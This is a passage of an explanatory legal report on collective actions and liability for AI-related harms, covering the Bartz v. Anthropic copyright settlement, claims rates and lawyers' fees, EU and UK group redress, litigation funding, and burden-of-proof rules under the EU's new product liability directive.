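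But Anthropic had also downloaded the sites' catalogues. These listed the ISBN of many books, which identifies the edition, and a hash for each file, a short code computed from the file's contents that identifies it. Anthropic had itself used this kind of data to remove duplicates and identify books. An ISBN leads to a copyright registration, which names an owner. Of the five million files from Library Genesis, Anthropic's expert pointed to ten that contained no book.

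Alsup refused to certify two other classes. One concerned Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated texts that Anthropic had also downloaded. It had no catalogue, only filenames, some as vague as "math". More than a thousand of the files were empty and several thousand were incomplete. A writer whose book appeared only in Books3 had the same complaint against Anthropic as the class members, but couldn't join them because the collection was so poorly documented. The other proposed class covered books that Anthropic had bought and scanned, and the fair use ruling had left those owners with little to claim.

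Anthropic also argued that authors didn't need a class action. Its lawyer said statutory damages are meant "to give litigation value to each individual case", according to the Daily Journal's *Judge certifies class against Anthropic for copyright infringement*. That may be true for a publisher with hundreds of titles, but a novelist with one book could expect perhaps $750 to a few thousand dollars. The class lawyers spent $2.6 million on experts and other expenses, excluding their own time.

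Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review the certification immediately. According to Law360, the company said it faced a "death-knell", meaning that certification could force it to settle regardless of the merits. The class eventually covered 482,460 works, so damages would have totalled about $362 million at the usual minimum of $750 per work and about $72 billion at the maximum of $150,000. Anthropic settled in August 2025, before the appeals court had ruled.

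### What the authors received

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín took over the case and approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the administrator collected class members' addresses from more than 170 publishers, writers' organisations, the Copyright Office and commercial databases, and sent notices that reached owners connected with 99.5% of the works. By April, owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3%. Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026) gives the final figure as 449,731, about 93%.

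Only 350 valid opt-outs arrived on time, covering 1,802 works. The judge rejected most late ones, including one from a Beverly Hills entertainment lawyer to whom the administrator had sent three notices. She accepted late opt-outs from an author in Mexico who couldn't read the English notice and had suffered a stroke, and from the author's nephew and co-author, who had missed the deadline by a week.

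The court received 54 objections or comments, and the judge overruled every objection. Many objectors said that $3,000 a book was too little when the law allows up to $150,000. The judge replied that the authors could have lost at trial and received nothing, and that a multibillion-dollar verdict might not have survived an appeal. Other objectors wanted Anthropic to delete its models, credit its sources or pay for licences, but the judge held that the settlement could not provide these things.

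Anthropic must destroy the files it took from the two sites and any copies made from them, unless the law requires it to keep them. It does not have to change Claude, and it says no commercially released model had those files in its training data. In return, the members gave up claims about past copying of the listed books, including copying for training. They can still sue over what Claude writes and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. Owners of books not on the list gave up nothing, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

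Anthropic is paying in instalments. The first distribution is $2,203.56 per work, and the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website announced that it would go out in the week of 23 November. Owners who disagree about how to divide the money for a work will receive it in a later round. Anthropic owes another $450 million plus interest by September 2027, or sooner if it raises enough money. After fees and expenses, the total should be about $3,060 per claimed work before interest. An author may have to share this with a publisher.

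Very few classes are this easy to pay. The defendant had a catalogue of the books it took, a government register named the owners, and the law set a range of awards, so nobody had to argue about what each book was worth. Members also had a few thousand dollars to gain by filling in a form, and trade associations to remind them.

The class was manageable partly because it excluded many people. Anthropic downloaded about seven million files, but fewer than half a million works qualified. Many files were duplicates, but others were books whose owners had not registered them in the United States in time. Several Italian publishers unsuccessfully asked the judge to add works to the list. An owner who registered too late still has a claim against Anthropic but can't collect statutory damages. The provable loss on one pirated copy may be no more than the price of the book, so hardly anyone will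 bring such a claim alone.

### How many people usually claim

In most consumer settlements, a large majority of the class never files a claim. The Federal Trade Commission's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) uses data on 149 settlements from the companies that administer them. In cases that required a claim, the median claims rate was 9%. The average weighted by the number of people notified was 4%, because the largest classes tended to have the lowest rates. About 10% of people who were mailed a packet with a claim form filed a claim, compared with about 3% of those who were notified by email.

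| Settlement | Approximate share who claimed | Approximate payment |
|---|---|---|
| Typical consumer settlement in the FTC's data | 9% (median) | Varies |
| Facebook users' personal data, $725 million | 10% | $30 |
| Facebook face recognition, $650 million | 23% | $400 |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, $1.5 billion | 93% of works | $3,060 per work, often shared |

In the Facebook personal data case, which is more recent than the FTC's figures, more than 28 million people applied. Users could claim in 2023, and payments began in 2025. The table suggests that people claim more often when the payment is larger, but four rows are too few to prove it. Authors in the Anthropic case also received far better notice than most consumers do.

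A settlement can avoid the problem by paying people automatically. The maker of a subscription chatbot knows who its customers are and usually has a way to refund them, so a judge could reasonably ask why they should have to fill in a form. Automatic payment is much harder when a company doesn't know whom it harmed, as with people whose photographs it copied from the web.

### Lawyers' fees and deterrence

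Low claims rates lead critics to complain that class actions mainly benefit lawyers. In *Pearson v. NBTY* (2014), a settlement over joint-pain supplements covered about 12 million buyers, but only 30,245 filed claims. They received $865,284 in total, while the trial judge awarded their lawyers $1.93 million. The lawyers had valued the deal at $20 million by counting money that buyers could have claimed but didn't. A federal appeals court rejected the settlement and said the fee should depend mainly on what the class members received.

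Authors who sued Anthropic did much better. Their lawyers first asked for $300 million, 20% of the fund, and then reduced the request to $187.5 million. Judge Martínez-Olguín calculated that this was nearly seven times the value of their time at normal rates, about $27.1 million. She allowed 3.75 times that value, or $101.6 million, which is about 6.8% of the fund. Her reduction from the $187.5 million request was worth about $191 per claimed work. She also reduced the payments to the three named claimants from $50,000 to $15,000 each, and withheld a tenth of the lawyers' fee until they account for how the money was distributed. In September, Class Counsel reported appeals only from other law firms, including Edelson, that the judge had left out of the fee.

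The fee still comes to almost $3,000 for each hour the lawyers worked or expected to work. The argument for paying several times the normal rate is that class lawyers earn nothing when they lose. At 3.75 times, they break even if they win about 27% of such cases (1 ÷ 3.75), and at the multiple they requested they need to win only 14%. It is hard to say which multiple is right, because nobody knew the authors' chances when the lawyers took the case. Judges also disagree about fees. In July 2025 another judge in the same district gave the lawyers for college athletes 20% of a settlement worth nearly $2 billion.

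Defenders of class actions add that they are meant to deter misconduct as well as compensate people. A company that expects to pay for cheating people has a reason not to do it, whether the money goes to customers, charities or lawyers. This argument is strong when the company pays a fixed sum, as Anthropic did, but weak when unclaimed money goes back to the company. For example, if a business agrees to pay up to $10 million, 5% of the members claim and the lawyers collect $2.5 million, the business pays $3 million, of which the members get $500,000.

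*Bartz* is mixed evidence that class actions deter developers. Anthropic began buying and scanning books in 2024, the year the authors sued, so it may have changed course before their lawyers contacted it. The case gives other developers a clearer reason to avoid piracy, because a pirated copy of a $20 book can now cost them about 150 times the price of buying it.

Class actions can be a poor deterrent if companies also pay to settle weak claims. A company with a 5% chance of losing $20 billion faces an expected loss of $1 billion, so its directors may prefer to settle for several hundred million dollars. An early appeal against class certification offers some protection, but appeals courts can decline to hear one and turn down most requests.

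## Collective actions in Europe and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, approved organisations such as consumer associations usually bring collective cases, rather than law firms with a few named clients. Approved organisations have won orders against AI products, but they find it much harder to win compensation, especially when a company has misused people's data without costing them money.

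### What EU law requires

The Representative Actions Directive requires every EU member state to offer at least one procedure for both injunctions and redress, according to the text on EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's legal database. Redress can mean compensation, a refund, a repair or a lower price. Governments decide which organisations can bring these actions. To sue in other member states, an organisation must be non-profit, have at least a year's record of protecting consumers, and be independent of businesses with a stake in the case. As of 15 June 2026, 81 organisations had that status, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site.

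Under *Directive (EU) 2020/1828* (2020), an organisation can seek an injunction without proving that anyone lost money and without consumers signing up. For redress, each member state chooses between opt-in and opt-out, but people who live in another member state must opt in. Article 9 lets consumers collect what the court awards without suing separately. If the organisation loses, it normally pays the company's costs, and the consumers do not.

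The directive covers breaches of the laws listed in its annex, which include the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 110 of the AI Act added that Act to the list. A consumer association can therefore ask a court to stop a company from running a chatbot that does not tell users they are talking to a machine. But the AI Act gives nobody a right to compensation, so an association seeking money must base its claim on another law. The directive also protects people only as consumers, so it may not cover rejected job applicants, even though the AI Act closely regulates hiring software.

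There is no official count of these cases, because governments do not have to send their first figures to the European Commission until June 2027. The European consumer organisation BEUC tracks them in a newsletter, *From collective harm to redress* (2026). Its March, June and September issues describe cases in eight member states, with the most in the Netherlands and Germany. The newsletter covers only a selection of cases, but it suggests that hardly anyone uses the procedure available to consumers in much of the EU. Spain has not finished writing the directive into its law, more than three and a half years after the deadline.

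A developer with users across Europe may also face separate cases in several countries. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a single court can hear a competition claim for all the affected users in its country, as NOVA Consumer Lab's *Review of the case law of the European Court of Justice* explains. EU law still has no special rule letting one court hear such a claim for affected users across all of Europe.

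### What a privacy violation is worth

Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for "material or non-material damage", so they can claim for distress as well as lost money. In the leading case, Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to work out which political parties people probably favoured, and a man who was upset at the party it had matched him with asked for €1,000. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a violation alone does not entitle anyone to money and that the claimant must show it caused damage, though the damage does not have to be serious (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-300/21*, 2023).

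The Court left the amount to national judges. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a leak in which outsiders had collected the details of some 533 million Facebook users. It held that losing control of one's data is damage in itself, even if nobody misuses it. €100 is suitable compensation for this "mere loss of control", according to *Following BGH ruling on Facebook data leak* (2024) by vzbv, Germany's federation of consumer organisations. Rhein-Zeitung's *Gigantisches Datenleck* (2026) reports that in October 2026 an appeals court in Munich ordered Meta to pay two users €100 each.

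Under the loser-pays rule, a €100 claim is far too small to justify suing alone, but 100,000 such claims brought in one case total €10 million.

### The same claim in three countries

Suppose a chatbot company uses a million people's private conversations to target adverts without valid consent, but nobody loses money. Whether those people can claim together depends heavily on where they live.

| | Netherlands | Germany | UK, as a data claim | UK, as a competition claim |
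|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | A non-profit with enough support | An approved consumer organisation | The users, in their own names | A representative whom a tribunal approves |
| Who is included | Residents, unless they leave | Users who register | Users who sign up | Residents, unless they leave |
| Can everyone claim a standard sum? | Possibly; the EU's top court may decide | A Berlin court said no | No | The tribunal can award one total for the class |

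**The Netherlands** has had an opt-out system since 2020 under a law called WAMCA, so a foundation could claim for all the Dutch users without signing each of them up. In a case against TikTok, a lower court found claims for distress too individual to combine, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in October 2025.

The company would first challenge the foundation's right to bring the claim. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit to claim compensation for them. It also lets states allow non-profits to act without authorisation, but that part of the article does not mention compensation. A Dutch court has asked the Court of Justice whether opt-out claims are possible at all, according to the law firm CMS's account of the TikTok case. *Applied country report the Netherlands* (2024), a university study, concluded that Article 80 does not prevent such claims. If the Court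 rules them out, Dutch foundations will lose their main advantage in privacy cases.

The foundation must also show that it represents enough of the users. The Privacy Collective sued Oracle and Salesforce in 2020 over the tracking of ten million Dutch internet users, and six years later no court has decided whether the tracking was lawful. It wants at least €500 for each user, or €10 billion from the two companies together, according to Houthoff's *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity*. It offered clicks on a "like" button on its website as evidence of support. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in July 2026 that anonymous clicks are not enough unless the foundation can connect them to real people. Koeman and Hoeksema (2026), two Dutch lawyers, note that a foundation can fix such a weakness during an appeal.

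**Germany** requires each user to register. Vzbv's case over the Facebook leak is free to join, but only about 14,000 people had registered by 1 October 2025, according to Particle.news' *Facebook Data Leak Case Opens in Hamburg*. That is about 0.2% of the around six million people in Germany affected by the leak, although others still had time to register. *Meta faces potential settlement as German court weighs jurisdiction, ECJ referral* (Tar, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Hamburg court was still considering whether it had jurisdiction.

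German claims must also be similar. In a redress action, the court first decides the common questions and sets out what each person must show to be eligible. An administrator then pays everyone who meets the test, without examining how the violation affected them. A Dutch foundation, SOMI, used this procedure to demand at least €750 for each German user of the social network X, over tracking and a bug that exposed contact details. The Berlin Court of Appeal rejected the case in April 2026. According to Gibson Dunn's *German Court Rejects Collective Damages Claim Under GDPR* (2026), the court held that the damage depends on factors such as how sensitive the data was, how worried the person became and whether the data had already leaked elsewhere. The court also refused to award everyone a basic minimum.

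That refusal is hard to reconcile with the €100 awards. If individual Facebook users can each get €100 for losing control of the same kind of data, a court could surely award that much to all of them and leave people with worse injuries to claim more. The Federal Court of Justice can still reverse the Berlin ruling. For now, the German procedure works better for claims about price rises than for claims about privacy. A consumer association is suing Amazon over an increase in its Prime membership from €69 to €89.90 a year, and Amazon's records show what every member paid. A similar case over the price of an AI subscription would avoid most of the argument about individual harm.

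**The United Kingdom's** Supreme Court closed the opt-out route for claims over loss of control of personal data in *Lloyd v Google* (2021). Richard Lloyd, a former director of the consumer group Which?, sued on behalf of about four million iPhone users whose browsing Google had secretly tracked. He suggested £750 each, or about £3 billion in total. He deliberately left out distress so that nobody would have to prove how they felt. The court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that the statute then in force required proof of damage for each person and that loss of control was not enough.

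Lloyd could have asked the court for only a declaration that Google broke the law, leaving users to claim damages later, but a declaration brings in no money to pay for the case. In December 2024 the Court of Appeal also rejected a claim on behalf of about 1.6 million patients whose records a London hospital trust had given to Google's AI company, DeepMind. Their representative had relied on privacy law instead of data protection law.

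People can still sue together in their own names. More than 400 current and former police officers did so after a pension administrator posted their benefit statements to old addresses. Clifford Chance's *Lessons from 2025 rethinking thresholds in privacy class actions* (2026) treats the case as part of a trend towards accepting more claims. The Court of Appeal held in 2025 that British data law has no seriousness threshold. But each claimant has to sign up, which is much harder to organise for a million strangers than for 400 colleagues.

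Competition law still offers an opt-out route, through the Competition Appeal Tribunal. The academic Liza Lovdahl Gormsen is using it against Meta on behalf of about 45 million Facebook users. She argues that Meta abused its dominance by making people hand over their data to use Facebook. The tribunal let the case proceed in February 2024, and the Court of Appeal refused Meta permission to appeal that October, according to Join the Claim's *Did Facebook unfairly profit from your data?*, a page that advertises the case. In April 2026 the tribunal also approved a £2 billion claim by Which? over Apple's cloud storage, for about 40 million people, or £50 each.

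The chatbot users could try the same approach, but only if the company dominates its market. Judges also look at the substance of a claim. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal blocked an £800 million competition claim against water companies because the claim depended on what the companies had told their regulator about sewage, which is a matter for the regulator to enforce.

### Who pays for the case

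In Europe, an outside investor often pays the lawyers in a collective action, and usually agrees to cover the other side's costs if the case fails. If it succeeds, the investor takes a share of the money. In American class actions, lawyers working for a contingency fee finance the case themselves.

Dutch funders take up to 25%, according to the law firm Freshfields. German law caps the share at 10%. heise online's *German-Austrian attack on Meta's business model* reports that the funder Padronus would receive 9.5% in a Hamburg case that demands €5,000 for every adult user of Facebook or Instagram in Germany. Ireland bans commercial funding.

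The size of the share decides which cases a funder can take. Suppose a case costs €2 million and has a 50% chance of success, and ignore any costs that the losing side repays. A funder with a 25% share breaks even if the award is €16 million:

0.5 × 0.25 × €16 million = €2 million

At €100 each, that takes 160,000 people. If the funder's share is 10%, the award must be €40 million, which takes 400,000 people. The 14,000 people who had registered for the Facebook case would earn a funder with that share €140,000. Vzbv can bring such a case because it receives public money and does not need to make a profit. Capping the funder's share to leave more for each consumer can therefore mean that no case is brought, particularly where consumers must opt in.

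In *PACCAR* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a contract giving a litigation funder a percentage of the damages is a "damages-based agreement", which Parliament had banned in opt-out competition cases. Funders therefore rewrote their contracts to take a multiple of what they had invested, and the Court of Appeal accepted this in July 2025. A bill to reverse the ruling lapsed at the 2024 election. In December 2025 the government said it would legislate to restore the position before the ruling.

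The change matters to consumers when a case settles for little. A funder that invests £10 million in return for three times its money is owed £30 million, whether the settlement is £40 million or £400 million. Walter Merricks, who sued Mastercard over card fees on behalf of about 44 million people, once valued the claim at £14 billion. He settled for £200 million, with payments capped at £70 a person, and the tribunal approved the deal in 2025. His funder had opposed it as too low and began arbitration against him.

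Other settlements have paid even less. A train company agreed to pay passengers up to £25 million over its fares, but passengers claimed only £216,485. In January 2026 the tribunal approved a £92.75 million settlement with shipping companies accused of fixing the price of transporting more than 17 million cars, BEUC reports. That is about £5.50 a car before deductions.

### Whether to restrict these cases

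Those payouts are the best argument for limits. A case in which passengers receive less than 1% of what the settlement promised them is hardly worth years of a tribunal's time unless it deters the company. Big claims can also be weak. About 1.6 million people joined claims in England against carmakers over diesel emissions, and the High Court rejected most of the allegations in July 2026.

ECIPE's *Collective Action in the Netherlands*, from a business-minded Brussels think tank, estimates that growing litigation could cut €5.5 billion from the value of 31 Dutch companies that invest heavily in research. That figure comes from the paper's high-growth scenario and relies on American evidence, and some of the loss would be money the companies owed to people they had harmed. However, a five-year evaluation of the Dutch law found fewer collective actions than before the law took effect, according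 to Loyens & Loeff's *5 Years Of Dutch Class Actions Under The WAMCA* (2025).

By contrast, the consumer group BEUC and nine other organisations call the directive's promise largely unfulfilled in *Redress and enforcement*. Dutch courts take an average of 554 days to decide whether a collective action may go ahead. A Slovenian court took almost four years to dismiss a case against a bank at that stage. Bulgaria now ends a compensation case if fewer than ten consumers join in time, and has no clear way for a winning association to recover its costs. BEUC's *Collective Redress Two years on* (2024) proposes using fines on companies to pay for cases, as Canada, Chile and Israel do.

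Funding from fines would help with cases that investors won't fund. When investors do pay, a judge can prevent the worst results by setting their return at the end, once it is known what the class received. This avoids a cap that stops cases from starting. Portugal does this, and its courts have asked the Court of Justice whether an organisation is still independent if a funder pays for both its case and its board members, according to BEUC. A strict ruling could cut off much of the money for these cases across Europe.

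### Cases over AI

The first large dispute was over Meta's plan to start training its AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts on 27 May 2025, unless users objected. A consumer association in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Cologne appeals court for an emergency order to stop this. The court refused on 23 May, taking the provisional view that Meta had a legitimate interest in using the posts and was not breaking the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. PwC Deutschland's *Verwendung personenbezogener Daten zum KI-Training verstößt laut OLG Köln nicht gegen DMA* (2025) discusses the court's view on the Digital Markets Act.

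SOMI then tried another German court. Tar (2025) reports in *Meta sees German injunction bid over AI training rejected in privacy case* that by August it had also lost, but only because it had filed too late. Court documents in that case suggested that the training probably did violate EU privacy law. Timing matters a great deal in these disputes because there is no easy way to remove a person's posts from a trained model.

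The Austrian privacy group noyb had also sent Meta a formal warning in May 2025, threatening to seek an EU-wide injunction and then damages. Noyb still lists the injunction as "Planned". It has moved faster against CRIF, a credit agency that scores almost every adult in Austria, mostly from their address, age and gender. In June 2026, noyb asked a Vienna court to stop the scoring, and it is preparing a second case seeking about €500 a person.

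SOMI returned to Germany in February 2026 with a claim for damages over Meta's AI training and what it calls the "addictive design" of Meta's chatbot, according to MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026). It wants up to €7,000 per person, depending on the person's age, whether they had an account and whether they used the chatbot. Those categories may be fair, but they also draw attention to differences between claimants, and such differences defeated SOMI's case against X two months later.

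Vzbv has done better by asking only for an injunction. It sued Snap over My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat, which is open to children from the age of 13. In *33 O 120/24* (2026), the regional court in Cologne (Landgericht Köln) forbade Snap to use what people tell the chatbot for advertising in the way its pop-up notice described. Each breach could cost Snap up to €250,000. According to Föhlisch's *LG Köln*, Snap needs users' explicit consent before it processes sensitive information, even if they volunteered it. The court also told Snap to stop preselecting alcohol and gambling as advertising topics for minors.

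Vzbv did not need to find a user who had suffered, or to put a value on anyone's distress. Even so, the judgment took more than two years to obtain and was not yet final in mid-October, according to *Landgericht Köln* (Hesse, 2026). Snap must pay vzbv's legal costs and a further €242.99, but it owes its users nothing. Users who want compensation will need to sue separately, and they may have to do so individually unless the Federal Court of Justice overturns the Berlin ruling.

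## Shifting the burden of proof and forcing disclosure

Vzbv won its order against Snap largely on the text of a notice that any Snapchat user could read. A user who says My AI injured her would have a much harder case, because she would have to prove what the chatbot did and how it harmed her. Snap holds most of that evidence, so some laws make a company in its position hand over its records or disprove part of the claim.

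### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant normally has to prove that the company did something wrong, that she suffered damage, and that the wrong caused the damage. In a negligence claim the wrong is fault, meaning carelessness, and in a product liability claim it is a defect, meaning the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. If the evidence leaves the judge undecided on any of these points, the claimant loses.

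Suppose an app tells a woman, from a photograph, that her mole is harmless, and a doctor later finds that it is a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The mistake alone does not prove that the app is defective, because even a good test misses some tumours. She needs to know how many the app misses, and probably only the developer has tested it on thousands of photographs. To prove fault, she would also need to know what the developer's staff knew about the misses.

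Her expert cannot easily fill the gap by testing the app. Many AI systems give different answers to the same input, so a second scan may come out differently. The developer may also have replaced the model since she used it, so the expert would be testing a different product. Even with the right version, it may be impossible to explain why the model misread one photograph. She may need that explanation to connect the mistake to a design fault, such as training the model mostly on images of pale skin.

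Medical records usually prove a physical injury. Damage is harder to prove when the AI affected only a person's chances or worsened an existing illness. A rejected job applicant may be unable to show that she would otherwise have got the job, and the family of a chatbot user with depression has to separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of the illness.

These difficulties are older than AI. The European Commission's 2018 evaluation of EU product liability law found that about half the unsuccessful claims it examined failed because the claimant could not prove the defect or its link to the damage. CMS reports that many respondents to a later public consultation also saw the burden of proof as an obstacle.

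### Ways to lighten the burden

| Rule | What changes | What the claimant still has to prove | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | The company must hand over relevant records | Everything, but with better evidence | Discovery in American lawsuits |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court infers one fact from another unless the company disproves it | The fact that triggers the presumption, and everything it does not cover | A defect, when a company withholds evidence under the new EU rules |
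| Full reversal of the burden | The company must disprove a point from the start | Everything else | Fault, in EU data protection claims |
| Strict liability | The company's carelessness no longer matters | Defect, damage and causation | Most product liability claims |

Strict liability does little to help the woman with melanoma if she cannot prove that the app was defective. A duty to disclose could give her access to the app's accuracy tests, but she might still need an expert to explain them. Laws therefore often combine these rules.

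### The EU's new product liability directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) combines strict liability with disclosure and rebuttable presumptions. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 and treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. A free chatbot also counts if a company supplies it commercially.

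Under Article 9, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court must then require the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The judge can order the company to present technical material in a form people can understand, and can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them. This is a large change in countries where claimants have had little access to a company's files. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the article goes beyond existing Belgian rules, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an update from Reed Smith, a law firm that advises companies.

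Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but lightens it. The court presumes that the product was defective if

- the company fails to disclose evidence that it had to disclose;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use.

Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes.

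A broader presumption helps when the evidence remains too technical even after disclosure. If proving the defect or causation would be excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the defect or causal link is likely. The directive's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, list machine learning as an example of such complexity. A claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works or why its workings make her case hard to prove.

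How much this helps depends on the country. German judges ordinarily must be convinced to the point where they have no reasonable doubts, so "likely" is a much lower standard. Irish judges already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so a claimant who can show that a defect is more likely than not may gain little.

### A missed melanoma, step by step

Suppose the woman lives in Germany. The app went on sale in January 2027, advertised as missing fewer than 5% of melanomas. In February it classified her mole as harmless, and in November surgeons found cancer in her lymph nodes. She claims €100,000 for lost earnings, treatment and suffering.

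She has the photograph, a screenshot of the result, the pathology report and a dermatologist's statement that the photograph already showed warning signs. This evidence should make her claim plausible. The judge can then order the developer to produce its accuracy tests, similar complaints from other users and the record of her scan. The developer may object that its tests are a trade secret, but the judge can order disclosure and still keep them confidential.

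If the developer withholds the tests, the court presumes that the app was defective. If it complies, the documents might show that it skipped a safety assessment required by medical device law, which could lead to the same presumption. The rule on obvious malfunctions is meant for cases like an exploding glass bottle and won't help her, because a good diagnostic test can also miss a tumour.

The developer might also say it has deleted the version she used. The duty to disclose covers only evidence at its disposal, so a company that routinely deletes old models may escape the presumption for non-disclosure. But the deletion would make her case harder to prove, which supports her argument for the broader presumption. If the law required the app to keep a log and it was unable to, the court would presume a defect.

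Assume instead that the developer produces everything, and that its tests show the app missed 20% of melanomas. The woman can argue that the public was entitled to expect the accuracy it advertised. She must still deal with the fact that an app meeting the advertised standard would have missed some tumours. If it would have missed 5 in every 100, and her app missed those 5 and another 15, the chance that the defect explains her missed tumour is

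(20 − 5) ÷ 20 = 75%

That might not convince a German judge under the usual standard. But a late diagnosis is the typical result of a test that misses too many tumours, so the judge should presume causation once the claimant has established the defect. If the judge doubts that this presumption applies, the claimant can argue that proving why the model misread her photograph is excessively difficult, and a 75% chance should count as likely.

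The developer can still rebut the presumption. It could run her photograph through a version that meets the 5% standard, and if that version also clears the mole, the defect probably made no difference. It could also call a cancer specialist to show that the disease had spread before February. If she ignored a prompt to retake a blurred picture, the court might reduce her award.

Other defences look weaker. A developer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but here its own tests revealed the problem. It can't blame an update it controlled. The directive would also override a $100 liability cap in the developer's terms.

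If each side spends €30,000 under the loser-pays rule, the claim is worth bringing when her chance of winning is above 37.5%. If the new rules raise that chance from 25% to 60%, her expected result changes from a loss of €20,000 to a gain of €36,000.

If the app runs on another company's model, she can sue that company too, provided that the model was defective and made the app defective. This may be the best way to get the other company's records, since the directive does not regulate disclosure by companies outside the lawsuit. If she wins, the next victim has an easier case, because a court can find a product defective if it belongs to the same series as one already proved defective. Thousands of people may have used the same version of the app.

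### Which claims the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data not used for work. Discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial loss do not trigger liability on their own. The directive therefore does not help a job applicant rejected by biased software, a subscriber who overpaid for Copilot, or a novelist whose book a developer copied.

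Chatbot cases are harder because the directive does not treat information as a product. In *Krone-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The EU's Court of Justice held under the old rules that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer will compare its chatbot's answers to that advice. A claimant can reply that the software itself generates the answers and that its design affects how likely dangerous ones are. This argument is stronger for an app that classifies photographs than for one that writes general advice, but no court has decided the point under the new directive.

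### Why there are no rulings yet

Each member state must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith. Twelve others had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Germany passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, but that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

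An injured person in a country that has missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. She can ask the judge to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, or sue the state for failing to act. The wording of national laws may also differ. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding words than "excessive difficulties", although the directive doesn't expressly allow states to change that test.

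Courts have not yet ruled on AI under the directive because it does not yet cover any product. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) predicts that decisions will take some time even after the directive starts to apply. Someone must first be injured by a newly marketed product and then sue. Systems already on sale remain under the old rules unless the developer substantially modifies them. Putting a new model in an old chatbot may count as a substantial modification, so developers and claimants will probably argue over release dates in the first cases.

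### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive for claims based on fault. According to the Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022), a victim could have asked a court to order disclosure about a high-risk AI system, such as recruitment software whose provider had not followed the rules. EU Law Analysis (2023) explains that if the company refused, the court would have presumed non-compliance, and that the company could have rebutted any presumption about causation. The victim could have requested disclosure before suing, to help her decide whether a lawsuit was worth the cost.

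The second presumption concerned causation. A court could have presumed that a company's breach of a relevant duty caused the AI's output if the victim proved the breach and that it had probably influenced the output. She would also have had to show that the output harmed her.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (IAPP, *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*). It formally withdrew the proposal that October (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). A parliamentary committee had already called the proposal premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*).

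Some politicians want to revive the withdrawn proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act already provided a full rulebook. But the AI Act gives victims no right to compensation, so it doesn't replace the proposal.

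The withdrawal matters little to the woman with the melanoma, because the product liability directive does not require her to prove fault. It matters more to people harmed when a deployer carelessly uses a product that is not defective, and to people with losses the directive excludes. A rejected applicant can partly rely on discrimination law, which has its own rule for shifting the burden of proof.

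### What discrimination law has shown

EU discrimination law has used a two-stage test for more than twenty years. A claimant presents facts from which a court can presume discrimination, and the employer must then disprove it. The idea goes back to *Danfoss* (1989), which concerned a pay system so obscure that women could not tell why they earned less than men on average. The Court of Justice held that the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate.

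A Bologna court applied the same reasoning to an algorithm in December 2020. Unions had sued Deliveroo over a system that ranked food couriers partly by whether they turned up for booked shifts, which they said penalised couriers who missed a shift to go on strike. Deliveroo did not show the court exactly how the ranking worked, and the judge found indirect discrimination without needing an expert to analyse the algorithm. The court awarded the unions €50,000.

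Companies can also disprove a presumption. Robin Pocornie, a Black student in Amsterdam, complained that her university's exam software had trouble detecting her face unless she shone a lamp on it. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an equality body, found enough evidence to presume racial discrimination. The university then produced data from her exam sessions, and in October 2023 the institute concluded that the software had not discriminated against her.

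The first step can still be too hard for the claimant. Galina Meister, a Russian-born software developer, applied twice to a German company that turned her down without an interview. She asked whom it had hired and got no answer. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that she had no right to that information, although a court could take the company's silence into account. German courts then rejected her claim. An applicant who knows only that software gave her a low score is in much the same position.

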